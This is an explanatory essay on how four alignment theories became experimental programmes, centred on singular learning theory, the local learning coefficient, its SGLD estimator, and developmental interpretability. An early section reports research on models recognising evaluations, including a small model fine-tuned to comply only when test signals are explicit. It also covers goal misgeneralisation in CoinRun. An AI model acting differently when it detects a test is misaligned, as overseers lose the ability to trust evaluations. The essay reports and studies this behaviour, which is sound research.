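# Four alignment theories that turned into experimental programmes, and what each gained and lost

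## What it takes for a theory to give many people something to do

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, including future systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, change something and test it again. Some of it starts from questions that nobody yet knows how to test, such as what it would mean for a network to know something and not report it, or whether two networks that learn from the same world arrive at the same concepts. A conceptual agenda is a research programme whose main work is finding the right definitions, questions and proofs. Occasionally such an agenda develops an empirical arm, an experimental programme that many more people can join. This happened in different ways with singular learning theory, natural latents, shard theory and the problem of eliciting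 latent knowledge.

Conceptual agendas tend to have very few researchers. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, named roughly everyone its authors knew to be working directly on aligning superintelligent AI: the Alignment Research Center (ARC); a new non-profit, now called Resolution; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independent researchers. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, but it included research on the honesty and inner workings of present-day models, so the count depends heavily on the definition used. Single agendas have even fewer people. The data accompanying *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put between one and ten full-time people on the research around natural latents, though the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

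Money and a shortage of candidates explain part of this. The work itself is also hard to share, because someone with an unclear question can't divide it into parts for other people. Anyone who offers to help must first decide what would count as an answer, and that decision is most of the problem. So a talented newcomer will often start a new line of thought instead of speeding up the old one. The founders of Resolution write that research takes judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, that people acquire this judgment through long experience and close mentorship, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Once a good definition exists, others can help more easily. ARC has remarked of its own programme that if someone formally defines "explanations" of a network's behaviour, then finding them becomes a well-posed search problem.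 Many people can work on such a problem, and they can use computers to search.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (short pieces) of a text, and multiplies, adds and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate numbers it computes from a given input are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

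Developers design the training process rather than choosing a network's weights by hand. In almost all cases, they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

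Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves each weight a little in the better direction:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a surface over every possible setting of the weights. They call this surface the loss landscape, and training moves downhill on it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in a list of research problems that training runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, with some networks memorising their examples and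 others finding a general rule.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no correct answer to copy. The network, or agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the weights to make actions that tended to precede high reward more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing agents, and also language models after their initial training on text. The reward changes the weights, but the finished network doesn't necessarily pursue the reward, or even what the designers intended when they set it.

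### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training had favoured the intended goal. The levels varied a great deal in other ways, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same place. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly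 reduced the problem.

In another of their experiments, no goal was clearly the intended one. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and was then put in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent favoured colour over shape, and no one could have predicted this from its training scores.

A wider range of tests is part of the remedy, and the 2% result supports it. But this remedy depends on a model's behaviour under test being a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, which is now doubtful for language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random everyday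 one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best. The models were responding partly to style. In a side experiment, the identity of the model that had written an everyday transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The study also measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they raise the question unprompted and act on the answer.

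Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalised the difficulty in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what governs a model's behaviour, and let E be a finite set of tests. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution over the records that the tests could produce. If the two distributions are identical, P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D, then no rule that uses only the records can separate θ from θ′, even if they predict very different behaviour outside E. Such pairs are easy to construct when a model can detect tests. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to diverge when the signs were only implicit. The theorem follows almost by definition from its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro adds that tests still find real failures. But it shows that separating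 the hypotheses requires information other than inputs and outputs.

The obvious way to find out what a model has learned is to look inside the network, or at how it formed. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that training data shapes the structures that develop inside a model and that those structures determine how it behaves in new situations, so anyone who hopes to align a model by choosing its data needs to understand both steps. The paper also considers two opposing views, that such understanding is unnecessary for alignment and that it is out of reach. Understanding these structures takes more than reading the weights. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), a review of singular learning theory, notes that the role of any given parameter in a network is not uniquely determined, so even someone who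 checks the parameters cannot tell whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

### The four cases

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s and set it out in a book in 2009. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and others proposed using it to study how structure forms in networks during training, an approach they called developmental interpretability. The non-profit Timaeus took up the work.

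Natural latents come from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who set out in 2021 to test whether very different minds would settle on the same concepts. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of each other once its value is known, and that can be recovered from any single part, or from all but one. Wentworth and David Lorell published the core mathematics in 2023.

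In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which describes an agent's values as a collection of shards, learned influences on decisions that switch on in certain contexts. In 2023 Turner and several collaborators began experiments on a maze-solving network and then on language models, which they steered by adding fixed lists of numbers to the activations.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human judge would believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in December 2021 in the first technical report from ARC, which considered the problem central to alignment. In late 2022, Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman followed it with a paper on heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof.

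### Four questions to ask of each

The experiments on misdirected agents are a small example of a conceptual worry giving other people work to do. Researchers had argued in print for some years that a trained system might pursue a stand-in for its training objective. Langosco and colleagues took one of their maze designs from a suggestion by Evan Hubinger and another game, about keys and chests, from Matthew Barnett. Their work is therefore a convenient example for trying out the questions.

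1. *What did the theory supply that an experiment could use?* It may be a quantity that one can compute for a trained network, an intervention that one can make on it, or a score by which one can compare two attempts. The worry about stand-in goals supplied a recipe for an experiment: let the goal and the stand-in coincide in training, then separate them. A score followed easily, namely how often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

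2. *Could the experiments have counted against the theory?* The CoinRun agent could have gone for the coin, and then there would have been nothing to demonstrate. What stand-in it had learned was less clear. The coin had always lain next to a wall, so "go to the wall" fitted the main result as well as "go right" did, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour "go right". An experiment whose every outcome its authors would have welcomed is no test, though it may still be useful in other ways.

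3. *Can someone who does not know the theory do the work?* For CoinRun the answer is clearly yes. A student who has never read a word about alignment can download the code, change the levels and train another agent. If the answer is no, then each new contributor needs months or years of preparation, and the programme grows only as fast as its few experts can teach.

4. *Which part of the original question was dropped?* Langosco and colleagues began with a formal definition. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while its path τ is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They worked these probabilities out explicitly for a small gridworld. For the video games they named a plausible stand-in goal and checked that the agent's behaviour fitted it. The fear behind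 the research, of a highly capable system that deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, has no counterpart in CoinRun at all.

A narrower question is generally easier to hand to other researchers, but it is also more likely to leave out part of the original theory.

### What "led to" can mean

Saying that a theory led to an experimental programme can mean at least three different things. In a derivation, what the experimenters measure follows from the theory's own mathematics, as a planet's predicted position follows from a law of gravitation. A theory can also be a motivation, giving somebody a reason to try an experiment that a person with no interest in the theory could equally well have thought of. Sometimes the only connection is that the same people did both, one after the other.

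If a prediction is derived from a theory, its failure counts against the theory (or the assumptions that connect it to the experiment), and a surprising success supports the theory. If the theory only motivated a technique, the technique may work very well without making the theory any more likely to be true. Shared authorship is not evidence for or against the theory, although it may well explain why the experiments happened when they did.

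The four cases differ in how closely the later work is connected to the original theory, and the connection can be hard to determine even within one case. ARC has described its search for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output as its current approach to ELK, which suggests that the later work is closely connected to the 2021 problem. Yet *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC's survey of its own publications, describes only some of the many approaches in the ELK report as even somewhat related to heuristic explanations.

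## Singular learning theory and the number that made it measurable

Of the four theories, singular learning theory (SLT) has the experiments closest to its mathematics. Researchers now compute the local learning coefficient (LLC) for trained networks. This number comes from a theorem of Sumio Watanabe's, with approximations that let a computer estimate it. SLT is part of Bayesian statistics and covers models for which the classical theory gives wrong answers.

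### Why counting parameters fails

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution over data to each setting of its parameters. In a regular model, different settings always give different distributions, and every small change to the parameters detectably changes the predictions. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is positive definite. A straight line fitted to points is regular because any change to the slope or intercept gives a different line.

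Neural networks break both conditions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, counts almost every model that extracts hidden structure as singular.

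For regular models, statisticians have a standard way to weigh fit against complexity, the Bayesian information criterion. In one common form it is

n L + (d/2) log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best setting, d is the number of parameters and log is the natural logarithm. Lower is better, so an extra parameter must improve the total fit by at least ½ log n to pay for itself. Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), mentions a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. For that network the penalty comes to about 54 per image, whereas a model that guesses among the ten digits at random has a loss of only 2.3 per image. By this standard the network is far worse than guessing, and yet such networks recognise new digits well.

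### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior φ(w), which spreads belief over all settings, and after n examples it ends with a posterior proportional to exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w), where L_n(w) is the average loss on those examples. The share of belief that lands in a region of weight space depends on how low the loss gets there, and also on how much of the region has a loss that low. The free energy F combines the two. It is the negative logarithm of the posterior's total over the region,

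F = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

so a region with low free energy holds a lot of belief. Watanabe proved that for large n

F ≈ n L + λ log n

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The full expansion also has a term −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ equals d/2, so the formula reduces to the older criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that in a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often smaller.

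Geometrically, the coefficient λ describes how quickly V(ε), the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, shrinks as ε approaches zero. It shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, with an extra logarithmic factor when m is above 1. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one.

A model with one weight shows this. Let w be the weight's displacement from a solution, and suppose that the loss exceeds its minimum by w² near solution A and by w⁴ near solution B. Around A, the excess is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). Around B, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent of ε is λ, so λ is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B, although each has one parameter.

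The same example shows where log n comes from. The factor exp(−n w²) is close to 1 when w² is below about 1/n and falls quickly towards zero above that. The integral is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

Now let B have a slightly higher minimum loss than A. Leaving out the bounded terms, the two free energies are

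F_A = n L_A + ½ log n and F_B = n L_B + ¼ log n

and B has the lower one as long as L_B − L_A < log n / (4n). With n = 10,000 the right-hand side is 9.21/40,000, or about 0.00023. The posterior thus favours the simpler solution until its loss is worse by 0.00023 per example. With 100 examples the margin would be 0.0115, and with a million it would be 0.0000035. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy always wins in the end, but with limited data a simpler and slightly worse solution can hold most of the belief. *Patterning* (2026) uses Watanabe's name for this, internal model selection. When the amount of data passes the point at which two regions change places, the posterior jumps from one to the other, and the theory calls the jump a phase transition.

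### A coefficient for one trained network

Watanabe's λ describes a whole model, but anyone who has trained a network wants to know about the particular solution that training found. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a local version of λ for this purpose. The definition uses a small ball around a solution w* in which no setting has a lower loss than w*. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), is the exponent with which V(ε), measured only inside that ball, shrinks with ε.

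Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of bits. Halving an already small error ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify where in the ball the remaining settings are. In the example above, each halving takes half a bit for A and a quarter of a bit for B. The LLC also does not change under a smooth and reversible change of coordinates. Older measures of how flat a solution is, based on the curvature of the loss, can change when a network's weights are rescaled without altering what it computes.

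Computing an LLC exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but it works only for models with two parameters. Researchers have to estimate the LLC for real networks.

### How the estimator works

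The idea is to shake the weights around w* and see how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings are nearly as good, it rises little. Lau and colleagues define the estimate as

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n

The average runs over weights drawn from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The factor β flattens the posterior so that the samples spread out, and γ sets how strongly the quadratic term pulls them back toward w*.

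With one weight and no spring, the formula can be checked by hand. If the excess loss is w², its average under exp(−nβ w²) is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proves that, with this β, the average of n L_n(w) behaves like n L_n(w*) + λ log n, even in singular models. Subtracting n L_n(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ.

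A network has too many weights for anyone to draw the samples directly. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute the slope of the loss, ∇L_m(w).
3. Move the weights by Δw = (s/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβ ∇L_m(w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance s, where s is the step size.
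4. Repeat this for thousands of steps, recording the batch loss each time, and throw away the early part of the run.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n/log n.

Each step of the procedure takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Someone who doesn't know the algebraic geometry can run it, but they have to choose its settings, and the result depends on that choice.

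The step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples never spread out and the estimate comes out low; if it is too large, the estimate comes out high or the numbers overflow. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) notes that the spring γ must let the samples cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10, because a stiffer spring outweighs the slope of the loss. The run must also continue until the recorded loss stops rising, and in their own tests Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the run. If the samples wander into a region with lower loss than w*, the estimate can turn negative, although a true LLC cannot be.

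These choices don't carry over well from one network to another. Lau and colleagues used a step size 25 times smaller for the largest of the linear networks described below than for the smallest. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments.

### Checks against known answers

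Deep linear networks offer the best test at large scale. Their layers only multiply matrices, so a single matrix could compute the same function as the whole network. Many combinations of layers multiply out to the same matrix, which makes the model singular, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has worked out its learning coefficient exactly. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with roughly 100 networks in most classes and 54 in the largest. Their estimates of the coefficient followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both when they started from a known perfect solution and when they started from weights found by gradient descent.

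Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, but a randomly chosen perfect solution may have a higher one, so Lau and colleagues had been comparing their estimates with a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, addressed this by constructing solutions whose own LLCs they could calculate, and tested five sampling methods on them. Plain SGLD did well at typical solutions but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, those with the lowest LLC. Some step sizes gave the right average, but a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly by LLC. However, its estimates were consistently too high at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland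 have no explanation for this.

They then ran both methods on a small language model, where nobody knows the true value. When the step was too large, the RMSProp variant failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return a wrong number that looked plausible. Later work such as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned method. Deep linear networks are also an easier test than they look, because their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other networks it can be lower than that, so a method that works on deep linear networks may not work on others.

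A much smaller network, the toy model of superposition, made it possible to test the free energy formula as well as the estimator. The model compresses several inputs into a narrower layer and is trained to reconstruct them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used six inputs and a layer of width two. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the arrows' tips form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out. Chen and colleagues worked out the LLC by hand for three solutions.

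| Solution | Loss | LLC in theory | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The three estimates are roughly right, but each is between 6% and 17% too high. The network has 18 parameters, so no LLC in it can exceed 9, yet one estimate is 9.9. The estimates for two solutions with the same true value differ by almost 1. Chen and colleagues also chose the step sizes by hand for each group of solutions and discarded any run that spent more than 5% of its time below the starting loss.

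The prediction about the posterior is more impressive. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its LLC is 1.5 higher. The hexagon also has larger weights, which the prior makes less likely, and this adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two free energies are equal when 0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75, which gives n ≈ 601. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior with a standard method, using ten datasets for each value of n, and found that it shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The experiment could have contradicted the theory. However, the agreement depends in part on the 2.75, which comes from an assumption about the bounded terms that SLT does not supply. Without that term, the predicted switch would have been at about 445 examples.

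### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Watanabe's theorems are exact only for the Bayesian case, whereas gradient descent ends at one setting of the weights and computes no posterior. *Math for AI safety* plays down the difference, citing Khan and Rue's derivation of stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a more direct result. When SGLD moves along a set of equally good solutions, it is pulled from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and the pull grows without limit close to them. This is what SLT would predict. But SGLD has Gaussian noise added on purpose, while the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of batches.

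The toy model also provides contrary evidence, since Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior does. A process that takes small steps may never cross between two regions that are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each sudden transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior but not the other way round. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed in training, and was inconclusive for those two.

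Skalse rejects much else in SLT but does not press this objection, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A defender of the theory who commented on his post takes the objection more seriously. Networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution is available, and the commenter thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling.

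The objection weakens some uses of the theory more than others. The LLC is a property of the loss landscape at a point, so it is well defined however the network got there. But the claim that training favours a low LLC is unproven for gradient descent. Lau and colleagues suspect that it holds there, but acknowledge that the theory establishes it only for Bayesian learning.

### Finite data and an unproven sampler

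Watanabe's formula describes the limit of infinitely many examples. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob grants that for any given network the formula is right beyond some amount of data. But he objects that networks have so many dimensions that the errors at realistic amounts of data may be enormous, possibly exponential in the number of parameters. The match at 601 examples does not settle this, since it comes from a network with 18 parameters.

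The theorems also require the loss to be an analytic function, which is a strong form of smoothness. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, don't satisfy this. Skalse considers this a minor problem by itself, because smooth functions can approximate a ReLU, but a real one when combined with the infinite-data limit. In the toy model with four inputs, for example, the best solution is a square, where the loss is not smooth enough for a single LLC to exist. Chen and colleagues obtained values of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side from which they approached the square.

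Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution and found that they all limit how fast the slope of the loss can grow. Deep linear networks provably exceed the usual limits, so proofs that assume those limits don't cover them. The theorem behind the estimator also assumes a sharply bounded region, whereas the spring only discourages samples from leaving. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, the samplers do recover known local values, though why they do is an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the spring ad hoc and presents a rival method that omits it, estimating a local volume directly from a small number of samples.

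Researchers rarely rely on the absolute value of an LLC estimate. They fix the sampler settings and compare estimates across related networks or stages of training. They have used this method on language models and, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), on reinforcement learning. Lau and colleagues compared ResNet18 image classifiers trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, but their estimated LLCs differed, and the runs with lower estimates had higher accuracy on test images. Relative comparison is sensible because it makes a constant bias harmless, but it doesn't help when the bias varies from one solution to another, as it did between the second pentagon and the hexagon.

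### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Skalse's main criticism is of the bigger claim that SLT explains why trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on new data. A network with many more weights than examples can usually fit random labels, so most functions that fit its training data would do badly on new data. Training nevertheless tends to find functions that do well. In the explanation that Skalse attributes to SLT, the posterior concentrates where λ is low, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise. He accepts the concentration as a theorem but denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function.

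His counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that learns fourth-degree polynomials, arranged so that a complicated polynomial would have more room in weight space than a simple one. Murfet was not sure that the example, as first posted, had the ordering Skalse wanted, but he agreed at once that such models exist. Lau and colleagues later gave a cleaner one in response to Skalse. It has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

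f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function, which is very simple, and let f₂ be a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model differs from f₂ by a multiple of w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1 the squared error from f₁ grows as (1 − w)², and λ is 1/2. Bayesian learning with this model therefore favours the lookup table. Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, and they agree with Skalse that a bias towards low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. But they find the example contrived, because the weights of a real network seem to act more like source code than like a parameter that interpolates between two fixed functions.

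Murfet replied to Skalse by separating two puzzles. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the classical criterion implies that it should not. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to resolving this, apart from the questions about finite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise so well on the data people care about. Murfet conceded that SLT in its current form offers no deep reason for this, and Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet still held that the theory narrows the second puzzle. Watanabe's theorems express the generalisation error through the loss, λ and one other quantity, so the remaining task is to explain why these are low for networks on natural data.

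Skalse prefers a different explanation. He argues that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's weight space than complicated ones, and that gradient descent is roughly a random draw from the weights that fit the data. On this view, SLT is unnecessary. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that studying how much weight space each function occupies is itself learning theory for singular models, and could be counted as part of SLT. Skalse thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. The link between λ and simplicity is an extra assumption about neural networks, and the w⁸ model shows that it does not follow from SLT's mathematics.

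Murfet also accepted that introductory posts about SLT had led some readers to think it had solved the second puzzle. That impression has lasted, and one published summary of Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) credited the theory with explaining why neural networks generalise, which is more than Murfet had been willing to claim. In 2023 Murfet said SLT was instead valuable for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in a network as it learns. Skalse agreed that the theory would probably be useful there.

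## Developmental interpretability: experiments on how networks form

Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues published the plan for developmental interpretability in July 2023. They proposed to work out a network's mechanisms by following its formation during training, as a biologist learns an animal's anatomy by watching the embryo grow. Most interpretability research starts from the finished network. Their working hypothesis was that much of the structure appears in sudden transitions, which would show up as changes in the LLC.

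They expected this to help alignment in two ways. Evaluators could use detected transitions to decide when to examine a model and where to look. In the ideal case, developers could intervene before misaligned values or a capacity for deception had formed, or abort the training run. One commenter thought they had understated the plan's value, because extrapolation works while a model changes slowly between transitions but fails at the transitions themselves.

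### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the first major test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the input, with no change to the weights. They trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was given pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, which it had to infer to predict the next output.

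They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the resulting curve, and took its plateaus as boundaries between stages. Each model had five stages. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage. For the language model, they found the following.

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns to predict each token from the single token before it |
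| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first half of the induction circuit forms, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | The second half forms, and in-context learning appears |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The induction circuit completes repeated text. If "Prior Art" has appeared once in a document, the circuit predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. It consists of attention heads, the units of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Heads in the first layer record which token preceded each position, and heads in the second layer use that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

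The regression model first learned the best prediction it could make without the examples, and then learned to use them. Over the next two stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell during this period, and many weights in the network's normalisation layers went to zero. The average loss improved steadily, so a developer who watched only that would have missed the decline on large inputs.

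The stage boundaries came from the LLC alone, so they could have failed to match any change in behaviour, and in the last stage of each model they matched none. But Hoogland and colleagues chose their measures of behaviour for each setting and looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. A network in training is always changing somehow, so some matches were likely. A harder test would be to use the LLC to announce a transition before anyone knows what is coming. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody has yet demonstrated this.

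The falls in the LLC also don't fit the standard examples from SLT, in which learning moves from simple solutions to complex ones and the LLC rises. A fall at constant loss would still lower the free energy, so the formula allows it, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of these stages as an open problem. They also left the question of cause and effect to future work, although their original title included the word "Drives", which implies causation and was replaced with "and" in the journal version.

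### The argument over phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a large collection of particles, such as water freezing. In SLT, it is a jump by the posterior from one region of weight space to another. Machine learning researchers often use the term for any sudden change during training. The 2023 planners acknowledged that a single training run is like a single particle, which cannot undergo a phase transition in the physical sense. They conjectured that most sudden changes in training are still transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape governs both.

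A reviewer on the Alignment Forum considered the agenda among the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions should be its central object. SLT might explain generalisation whether or not there are transitions, and the reviewer thought explaining generalisation was more important, since an alignment method also has to generalise correctly. A universal theory of generalisation might also help to infer human values from behaviour, if a similar learning algorithm produces that behaviour.

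The reviewer also thought SLT lacked two pieces. One was a link between gradient descent and ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable. Perhaps a tractable sampling algorithm could stand in for ideal inference, with some geometric quantity determining how long it takes to settle. The other was an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. With both, the reviewer wrote, SLT would be the theory for understanding deep learning.

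The planners had already answered the first doubt in their proposal, where they said they believed that enough of a network's knowledge emerges in transitions to organise the subject, but not all of it. Later work has moved somewhat closer to the reviewer's view. Hoogland and colleagues wrote of "stages" bounded by plateaus, and expected the changes in larger models to be more gradual. In its review of its work in 2024, Timaeus accepted that researchers can use SLT to interpret a network without studying its development. The two pieces are still missing. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet describe the match between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis, and offer the success of their own experiments as further evidence for it.

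### From one number to many

An LLC for a whole network can show that something changed but not where. To find where, researchers use the refined LLC, in which the sampler moves the weights of only one component, such as a single attention head, and leaves the rest frozen. They can also measure the rise in loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. This gives a separate curve for each head and each kind of data. Timaeus and its collaborators used these curves to follow the heads of a small language model as they took on different roles, such as induction and bracket matching, and as some specialised in code and others in ordinary language.

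Susceptibilities give a finer picture. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one particular token in one particular context. They did not need to retrain anything to find out. The inputs are a trained network, a component C, and a token y with the text x before it. The sampler shakes the weights around their trained values, as it does for the LLC, and the susceptibility is

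χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in overall loss from moving C's weights alone, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over the sampled weights and equals, up to a constant, the derivative of φ_C's average with respect to that token's share of the data. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which a component's refined LLC changes as the data changes. After the researchers subtract each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

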